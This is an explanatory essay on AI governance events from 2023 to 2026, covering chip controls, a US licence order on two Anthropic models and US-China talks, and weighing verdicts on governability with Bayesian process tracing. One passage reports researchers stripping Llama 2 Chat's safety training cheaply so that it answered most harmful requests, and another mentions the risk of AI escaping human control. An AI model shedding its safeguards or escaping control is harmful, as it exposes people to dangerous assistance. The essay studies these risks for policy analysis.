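# What AI governance events of 2023 to 2026 show about whether advanced AI can be governed

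## What the verdicts are about and which events test them

AI governance is the attempt to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence through laws, policies, standards and institutions. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* broadly defines the branch that deals with the most capable systems as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect such systems from research through to use. Since 2022 governments have passed laws about these systems, restricted exports of the chips used to train them, and held a series of summits. People disagree about whether states can keep the most capable AI within limits they set, and an overall judgement on this question may be called a governability verdict. Optimists think states can if they choose to. Pessimists think capability spreads too fast for any limit to last. A group between them thinks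 states can govern some parts of AI for a time and other parts not at all.

The verdicts are about whether a government could stop the release of a new model, delay it, or attach conditions to it, and whether such limits would hold abroad, where other developers are working on similar models.

In June 2026 the US government tried to stop, delay and set conditions on frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the American developer Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said it could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export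 Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government could therefore do all three, at least for eighteen days and at least with American firms, but developers outside the United States did not have to do anything.

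### Governed in practice or only on paper

A technology is governed if its developers and users stay within a limit that a state has set and would otherwise have gone past it. The second condition excludes rules against things nobody wanted to do, because everyone obeys such rules but they change nothing. Compliance doesn't have to be perfect. A chip control still holds if smugglers get some chips through, as long as they are too few to defeat its purpose.

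By this standard, the existence of a law is a poor guide. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some models. In May 2025, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The June letter to Anthropic is the opposite case. Lutnick had no statute on AI models to cite and relied on general export-control powers in a way that Mondaq describes as novel, yet both models were offline by the end of the day.

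The usual alternative is to count governance arrangements. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses only public information to assess the "governance readiness" of 24 countries on 22 indicators, covering areas such as laws, institutions, standards and incident reporting. This is a sensible way to find gaps; fewer than 30% of the countries, for example, have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. But the indicators measure preparation, and a country could score well on all of them and still fail the first time a developer refused to comply. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power to halt an AI system "is a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it.

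Diplomatic agreements are even harder to judge by their outcomes. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so outsiders have no text against which to check either military's conduct.

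### Capacity and will

A limit holds only if a government has both the capacity and the will to enforce it. Capacity is the practical ability to find out who is breaking a rule and make them stop. Will is the decision to make the rule and keep it. The June episode shows the difference. The Commerce Department was as able to keep Fable 5 off the market on 1 July as it had been on 29 June, but Lutnick had changed his mind about doing so.

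This distinction determines how much we can learn from a government's inaction. BIS never tried to enforce the Diffusion Rule, so its retreat is evidence about will but almost no evidence about whether a worldwide licensing scheme would have worked. Readers confuse will with ability if they count every abandoned rule as proof that AI is ungovernable, or if they assume that a government could enforce a rule merely because it has chosen not to.

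Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes nearly the same distinction. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, and asks what would make governments lose the option of restraining AI later. Barnett defines keeping that option as major governments still being able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to see further development as unacceptably risky. Threats to it include technical ones, such as untraceable chips, and political ones, such as company lobbying or a refusal to admit foreign inspectors.

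In practice each affects the other. A state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so Barnett expects lasting restraint only where states can verify what the others are doing. If inspectors cannot see into a rival's data centres, a state will probably become less willing to keep its own limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe the same problem among companies, since each can slow only its own work.

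### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are random at the start of training. The developer feeds in text and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on many trillions of tokens, the weights encode what the model can do, and further training turns it into a usable assistant or agent.

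All of this is arithmetic, and its quantity is measurable. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each weight and each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

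Under this rule, a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A specialised AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running continuously would finish training the model in about 104 days.

Those ten thousand chips are why governments think they have a means of controlling AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its case for nuclear-style institutions on such chips. It describes training as dependent on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for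 the lithography machines that print the circuits. This makes the chips a chokepoint, meaning an input that few firms supply and developers cannot easily replace.

Lawmakers have used the same arithmetic to decide which models a law should cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's 2025 law sets one at 10²⁶, so the model in the example would fall above the first and below the second. Developers can work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed a threshold, but compute is only a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what the model can do. The World Internet Conference instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed figure, which gives developers less certainty before training begins.

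Compute becomes a worse stand-in for capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. The estimates Barnett collects say the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP today, then after two years at the slow rate it would need about 10²⁴, which still takes a large cluster. At the fast rate it would need under 3 × 10²¹, and a single chip of the kind in the example could train the model in about 80 days. Lawmakers would have to lower their thresholds now and then at the slow rate, while at the fast rate thresholds would soon be useless. The published estimates are too far apart to show which rate is closer to the true one.

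Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett compares 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training with a single cluster of a few chips for running the model. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so they are easy to copy. Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted.

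Whether a model can be shut down therefore depends largely on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. It can end that access at any moment, as Anthropic did on 12 June, and a government that can compel the developer can compel the shutdown. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and a government would have to look for the people running the model one by one.

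Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that officials are struggling to define what legally counts as an export for closed models, whose weights never leave the United States while customers everywhere use what the models can do. Hardware raises a similar difficulty, since a Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country without any chip entering China. BIS (2026) gave that route as the reason for its new rule of November 2026.

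### The events, October 2022 to November 2026

The dates below for the chip rules come from Morrison Foerster, and those for the orders to Anthropic come from Mondaq and Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| July 2023 | Meta releases the weights of its Llama 2 models |
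| November 2023 | Governments, the US and China among them, sign a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2025 | The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases the weights of its R1 model |
| February 2025 | Governments meet at the Paris summit |
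| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier models |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
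| February 2026 | Governments meet at the New Delhi summit |
| 12 June 2026 | The US Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June 2026 | The department exempts selected organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | The department lifts the requirement for both models |
| September 2026 | The head of Anthropic calls for slower capability gains across the industry; the head of OpenAI agrees |
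| September 2026 | The US and China agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| November 2026 | Bessent reports a Trump–Xi agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect |

Before these events, people could judge whether states could govern advanced AI only from theory or from experience with other technologies. The review *Advanced AI Governance* lists abstract models, wargames, and histories of how societies began regulating a technology and how well the regulation worked. Those histories are still useful, but AI models differ from nuclear weapons in many ways, and a sceptic can always argue that one of the differences matters. The events in the table involve AI itself. Officials applied rules to companies with billions of dollars at stake and to a rival state with strong reasons to evade them,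 and we can see how both responded.

The record is still thin. Its twenty-one rows are not all independent tests, because nine are decisions of the US federal government, and three of those are part of the June 2026 episode. It is also easy to miss cases where fear of the law stopped a developer from going ahead with a release, because developers seldom announce such decisions.

Most of the rules are also new. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule has no results to examine yet. None of the rules in the table caps the compute developers may use to train a model, which is the limit Barnett has in mind and the one that would burden developers and their governments most. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return lie.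 A limit may have held in 2026 because the hard part of governing AI had not yet begun.

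## What optimists, pessimists and those in between predict

Most people who write about AI governance assess one means of control, such as chips or treaties, rather than AI governance as a whole. Several of the writers below are hopeful about one means and gloomy about another, so sorting their verdicts into optimistic, pessimistic and conditional simplifies what they think.

### The optimistic case

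Most optimists begin their case with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines which inputs to an AI model a government could control. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled staff and compute. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, whereas compute comes from physical machines.

Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such clusters sit in buildings the size of several football fields, and their owners need permits and large power connections. Chips are also excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them. A cloud company can disconnect a customer, for example. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict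 the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast they run. Few firms supply them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made.

A government could therefore require cloud companies to report large training runs, steer chips towards projects it favours, or withhold them from a developer that breaks a rule. Sastry and colleagues think it has to act before a model is finished, because regulators could not find every copy afterwards.

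All of this concerns what society is able to do. The authors write that it could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so", and they disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable. They also admit that officials who find a data centre would still need reports from its owner to know what its chips are doing.

Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's authors, takes the argument further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). He treats the American chip export controls as the beginning of a nonproliferation regime, a system that limits how many countries or companies can obtain a technology. Governments would first make their own developers report and test frontier models. An international agency would check that governments did so, and countries without a certified system could no longer import advanced chips. Belfield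 finds this plausible partly because chipmaking is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while only one to three companies carry out many steps in making AI chips.

He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. He assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and he says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that stopped, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have been improving for years, so the second condition depends on how big an improvement counts as significant.

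Some optimists want to deal with cheating inside the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose to package each AI chip with a second processor, which would give inspectors verifiable information about what the AI chip has done and can do. A state might tamper with these processors in the factory, so inspectors would thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has compromised n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

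1 − (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and under 10% for 100. Secretly training a frontier model would take far more than 1,000 chips, so the tests would probably expose cheating on that scale. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a model out of the system. They accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would escape, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

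*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven mechanisms into a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training runs above a set amount of compute. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The mechanisms include limits built into the hardware, a global register of chips, and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, in which employers withhold tax before paying wages and auditors look for evasion later. Licences would likewise block most forbidden training runs in advance, and inspections would find the rest. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, although some, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use. They do not assume that governments have the will to use any of them.

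### The pessimistic case

The full pessimistic case combines three arguments that people usually make separately: software is easy to copy, each capability gets cheaper to reproduce, and states will not hold back while their rivals advance.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a capable model is copied onto somebody's own hardware, its developer can no longer watch for attempts to build a chemical or biological weapon, enforce the model's guardrails or check who is using it. The article gives DeepSeek's models as an example, since they are cheap to train and easy to run locally, and concludes that methods based on nuclear inspection are "no longer sufficient". Safety training also does little once the weights are public. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip.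 The altered model then answered the vast majority of requests for harmful information.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that reaching meaningful agreements before powerful AI arrives is "nearly impossible". He thinks the United States needs little from other countries on AI. Inspections would bring outsiders close to secrets that both Washington and Beijing now guard jealously. Smaller powers have little leverage, and either government may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

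Leicht also thinks governments disagree too much about how important AI is. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. He would have expected India to contest its place in the second tier, and the European Union to protest that the rule split its members between tiers. Their weak response suggested to him that diplomats had not grasped what was at stake.

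He thinks even a good proposal would run out of time because governments will change their minds about AI while they negotiate. He points to the EU AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal issue. When AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers, reopened the compromises and nearly stopped the law from passing.

But Leicht is less pessimistic than his title suggests. He expects narrow deals after something has gone wrong, such as a large cyberattack or an arms race that becomes too expensive. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain signed when it could no longer afford to compete, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he considers effective although it did not last. Though pessimistic about treaties, he is close to optimistic about domestic action, and writes that the United States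 could "quite easily" act through its own institutions if there were enough political support.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are pessimistic about nonproliferation rather than regulation in general. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights, "infeasible to enforce". They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that states and rich companies can afford the training. As costs fall, governments would have to watch more and smaller data centres, while malicious actors would ignore the licences. Narayanan and Kapoor also think successful nonproliferation would be dangerous, because if everyone relied on a few models,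 one flaw would affect them all at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

They want governments to build resilience instead, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include transparency requirements for developers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for people who defend computer systems. Several of these are binding rules on AI companies, and they reject the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation as false. A transparency law that worked would therefore confirm their view, while a lasting and effective ban on open weights would contradict it.

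The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors, calls the chip controls "a modest intervention". It doubts only that they can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because openly available models trail the frontier by "at most a few months". The authors consider orders to AI companies "tractable", since a president can act alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. But they object that governments would need more and more of these orders, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could make them useless. They mention licensing requirements for AI companies only as a rumour, so they seem to have written before the June 2026 order to Anthropic. They predict that governments that do not invest in resilience will be driven to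 more onerous and less effective measures.

### The conditional case

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policy can limit who builds the most capable AI models at any given time but cannot stop a particular capability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Building the most capable models costs more every year, while reproducing an existing capability gets cheaper. Export controls can therefore limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

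Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

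She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it. They could help power companies and hospitals secure their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment before a dangerous capability becomes common. Limited controls are worthwhile if they lengthen the interval. Toner does not promise that it will be long enough. She also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, and she has less faith that adaptation would work against it.

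*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that control is conditional on the number of developers. As developers multiply, limiting what they develop and how it spreads becomes less feasible, so societies should also learn to live with capabilities that have spread. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung worked on both this paper and the compute paper by Sastry and colleagues. The compute paper ends by warning that progress in hardware and software will weaken compute controls, and it recommends using the compute that governments can still control to prepare defences. The optimists and the conditional camp therefore disagree more about how long control lasts than about whether it is possible.

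### Where the verdicts part

The optimists' case depends on hardware remaining a chokepoint. American chip companies often say that China will sell whatever the United States refuses to sell. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toner rejected this argument for the hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips reportedly going to the United Arab Emirates, because China could not make comparable chips in such numbers. Sastry and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, US export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, though they add that it was already trying to do so before 2022. It is also hard to judge whether the controls have worked, because their supporters want different things from them. Toner told Rob Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about their goal.

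Efficiency gains weaken a government's control over older capabilities more than its control over the frontier. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. If the frontier is now at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency improves threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett collected, then in two years the frontier would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while matching today's best model would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵. A government that controlled the largest clusters would still control the frontier but would have lost much of its control over the older capability. That loss is tolerable if the older capability was harmless, but the pessimists are right about what matters if it was already enough to build a weapon.

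Older technologies offer mixed evidence on whether rivals can reach useful agreements. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that arms control can matter even when states break it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, yet only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. Optimists can reasonably hope for something similar with AI. Leicht would reply that such treaties needed a dire threat that everyone could already see. The United States and China may be able to agree on dangers they both fear. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, explores whether the two countries could cooperate against misuse by people outside any government.

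People also disagree about whether binding law can survive pressure from industry. Belfield expects compliance to cost developers a small fraction of what they spend on development, which would make the rules easier to accept. Leicht's account of the AI Act gives less reason for optimism, although he blames changing political priorities more than lobbying. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the opponents of California's defeated AI safety bill included both companies protecting their interests and scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority.

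There is less disagreement about weights that are already public, which even Sastry and colleagues say compute controls largely cannot reach. The dispute is about whether governments can prevent a release and whether delaying one is useful. Both Leicht and the Princeton authors think the US government could restrain closed developers, but it is an open question whether it would keep a restriction in place while foreign developers caught up.

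Some of these writers made their predictions early. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues predicted that compute controls would weaken, but that a few developers would probably keep making the most capable models. In May 2024, Bernardi and colleagues warned about the growing number of developers. In September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, Belfield expected AI summits every six to twelve months and thought that no start-up could raise the money for the largest training runs possible by 2030. Toner and Leicht both refer to developments of early 2025, so they already knew about the first export controls and summits.

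The table below is a reconstruction from late 2026, after the events it will help to judge, so its predictions deserve less credit for fitting an outcome than predictions published beforehand. No writer holds every view listed under a verdict. Leicht's forecast of narrow deals after a crisis is listed under the conditional verdict. That verdict deserves the most suspicion, because almost any outcome can fit it unless its holders say how long control will last. Toner comes closest to giving a figure, with a couple of years, while Narayanan and Kapoor speak of a few months.

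| Disputed point | Verdict | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does hardware stay a chokepoint? | Optimistic | Countries under chip controls stay short of advanced chips for many years | China soon builds clusters as large as the American ones |
| | Pessimistic | Smuggling, rental and Chinese production soon fill the gap | Chinese developers still lack chips years after the controls began |
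| | Conditional | Controls limit the largest clusters for some years, but not small purchases | Controls make no difference even to the largest clusters |
| Does efficiency defeat chip controls? | Optimistic | Developers with the most compute keep a clear lead | A developer with far less compute takes the lead and keeps it |
| | Pessimistic | Developers with little compute match the frontier cheaply and almost at once | The gap between developers with much and little compute widens |
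| | Conditional | Developers with little compute reach each capability months or years late | They reach it at the same time as the leaders, or never |
| Do rivals agree on limits? | Optimistic | The US and China move from declarations to limits that each can check | Talks produce no checkable limit, even after serious incidents |
| | Pessimistic | Rivals sign statements that cost them nothing | Both accept a costly limit and admit inspectors |
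| | Conditional | Rivals make narrow deals after a crisis | They sign a broad preventive treaty, or a grave crisis produces no deal |
| Does binding law survive industry pressure? | Optimistic | Legislatures pass binding duties and regulators enforce them | Lawmakers repeal or empty the duties before anyone enforces them |
| | Pessimistic | Lobbying and fear of falling behind block, delay or weaken the laws | A regulator makes a large developer change or withdraw a model against its wishes |
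| | Conditional | Duties to disclose and test survive; limits on development do not | A cap on training survives, or even disclosure duties fall |
| Can governments contain released weights? | Optimistic | Governments prevent the release of the most dangerous models | Developers release such models and no government can stop them |
| | Pessimistic | Open-weight models follow the frontier too closely for any delay to help | Open-weight models fall years behind, or governments repeatedly block releases |
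| | Conditional | Nobody can recall released weights, but the delay before release gives defenders time | Open-weight models reach new capabilities as early as closed ones |
| Can governments stop closed developers? | Optimistic | A government can halt a model for as long as it wants | A developer defies an order, or moves abroad and carries on |
| | Pessimistic | Governments soon give way, because rivals keep advancing | A government holds back a leading model for a year or more while rivals advance |
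| | Conditional | An order works at home and is useful until foreign developers catch up | An order fails at home, or stays useful after foreign equivalents appear |

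## How to judge what an event shows

An event favours one verdict over another only if it is more probable under the first. Even if pessimists expected the United States to refuse to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, the refusal supports their view only if optimists had less reason to expect it. Optimists claim only that states can govern AI if they choose to, and a state that declines to sign a declaration has not tried to govern AI and failed.

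### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how much an event helps. It is the probability of the event if one verdict is true, divided by its probability if the rival verdict is true. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on someone's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly a person favours one verdict over the other before the event, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favour it afterwards.

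Suppose a government refuses to sign a declaration on AI, and that the probability of this was 0.7 if the pessimistic verdict is true and 0.4 if the optimistic one is. With these invented numbers, the refusal is 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, times as likely under the pessimistic verdict. Someone who began with even odds should now hold odds of 1.75 to 1 in favour of pessimism, which is a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, or 64%. Someone who began by giving pessimism 80% should move to 88%, and someone who began at 20% should move to 30%.

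These two people still disagree, but they can accept the same ratio. For this reason, *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) suggests that researchers may report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds. From here on, each event's score is a likelihood ratio in favour of the named verdict. A ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 3 raises the probability of a verdict to 75%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 91%.

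Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, set a more demanding standard. They measure evidence in decibels, with every tenfold increase in the ratio adding 10 decibels. They call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, which any single event in AI governance is unlikely to approach. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that people could not reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel, a ratio of about 1.25. A ratio below that is therefore best treated as no evidence.

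The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence depends on which rival explanation is being compared. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a 2005 reform in Chile, when the right-wing opposition let the government abolish a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield thinks the opposition gave way because the president had publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government informants told her that the opposition's resistance had ruled out the same measure in several earlier reforms. One rival explanation is that Chile's consensual institutions produced the 2005 agreement. Those institutions had been the same all along, which makes the earlier resistance hard to explain, so Fairfield and Charman score the testimony at 30 decibels against this explanation, a ratio of 1,000. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. This fits the earlier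 resistance nearly as well as Fairfield's explanation does, so the same testimony scores only 3 decibels against it, a ratio of about 2.

Three verdicts on AI make three pairs to compare, but the ratios for two pairs determine the third, as Bennett (2022) explains in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman. Suppose the refusal to sign has a probability of 0.6 under the conditional verdict. The ratio of pessimistic to conditional is then 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.17, which is too small to help choose between those two verdicts. The refusal would be weak evidence for pessimism over optimism. Someone who started with a probability of one third on each verdict would end with 41% on pessimism, well short of 64%.

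### The four tests of process tracing

Process tracing uses evidence from within a single case to decide between explanations of it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described in 1997. The tests differ in how much a predicted result strengthens a hypothesis and how much the absence of that result weakens it.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible and settles nothing. The refusal to sign a declaration is an example.

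A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. If governments can stop closed models, we would expect an American developer to obey a lawful order to switch one off. If Anthropic had ignored the Commerce Department in June 2026 and kept selling access, the optimistic verdict on closed models would have been hard to defend. Its compliance does little to support that verdict, because pessimists could also expect a company to obey for eighteen days.

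Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing it does little to weaken the claim. A suspect found holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. If the United States and China capped training compute and let each other's inspectors into their data centres, that would be very strong evidence that rivals can agree on limits. They have not done so, but this is only weak evidence that AI cannot be governed, because such agreements would be rare and slow even if it could be.

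A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. An example would be the United States keeping strict chip controls for ten years while China did everything it could to build large training clusters. If the Chinese clusters ended up as large as the American ones, hardware would not be a chokepoint. If they remained far smaller, the pessimists would be wrong about how soon China can fill the gap. Real events are harder to interpret. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, so an optimist can blame any later Chinese success on the decision to relax the controls.

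*Test Strength* (Fairfield and Charman 2022) restates Van Evera's types of test in terms of probability. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a verdict and one rival.

| Test | Probability of the result if the verdict is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio if the result occurs | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 for the verdict | 2 for the rival |
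| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 for the verdict | 20 for the rival |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 for the verdict | 1.2 for the rival |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 for the verdict | 19 for the rival |

The four types are regions on a continuous scale, and Fairfield and Charman call the classification unnecessary in their 2017 article. Collier himself says nobody should treat the types as rigid. His example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If such a knife is extraordinary, it is a smoking gun for the theory that the trainer meant to injure the horse, but if it is only a little unusual, it is a straw in the wind. The names are still a useful shorthand for asking what a failure would have meant.

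Collier also notes that several weaker tests can together be as conclusive as one doubly decisive test. Holmes rules out two suspects with hoop tests and settles on the third, the horse, mainly because of straws in the wind. This works only if the list of suspects is complete. The three verdicts on AI may not cover every possibility, so the evidence can at most identify the best of the three.

### Events with a common cause

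Weak evidence can add up. If three governments refuse to sign declarations, and the refusals are independent under each verdict, their three likelihood ratios of 1.75 multiply to about 5.4. That raises the probability of the verdict they support from 50% to 84%.

Now suppose that one president made all three decisions. After his first refusal, the second and third are no longer surprising to anyone. The correct procedure is to ask how probable each event is given the verdict and the events already counted:

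P(A, B and C | verdict) = P(A | verdict) × P(B | A, verdict) × P(C | A, B, verdict)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second refusal has a probability of 0.95 under pessimism and 0.90 under optimism once the first has happened, and that the third has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95. Their ratios are 1.06 and 1.03, and multiplying these by the first refusal's ratio gives 1.9. Three refusals now raise the probability of pessimism from 50% to 66%, barely more than the 64% after one refusal.

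The most important common cause is the change of US administration in January 2025. It preceded the US refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration in February, the Commerce Department's decision in May to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump's order in December to challenge state AI laws. A pessimist who gave each event a ratio of 3 and multiplied the ratios would get 27, which is strong evidence. But because the events share a cause, the second and third may add little once the first is counted. If they add a factor of only 1.1 each, the total is 3.6, near the bottom of the moderate range.

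Two events can be dependent in this way even if neither caused the other. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an urn with two red marbles and one black. Someone draws a marble without looking at it, then draws a second, which is black. The first marble must be red, although the second draw cannot have changed its colour. In the same way, Trump's December order did not cause the refusal in Paris ten months earlier, but it makes it more likely that the refusal was part of a general policy, and so less likely that it was a separate test of whether countries can agree.

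Even the first of the three events may be weaker evidence than it seems. Voters chose Trump for many reasons, and his victory was probably about as likely in a world where AI is governable as in one where it isn't. If the probability that the new administration would refuse to sign was 0.9 assuming the pessimists are right and 0.8 assuming the optimists are, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.13. A pessimist can reasonably answer that limits on AI have to survive elections and that several did not survive this one, but there was only one change of government, so it should count only once.

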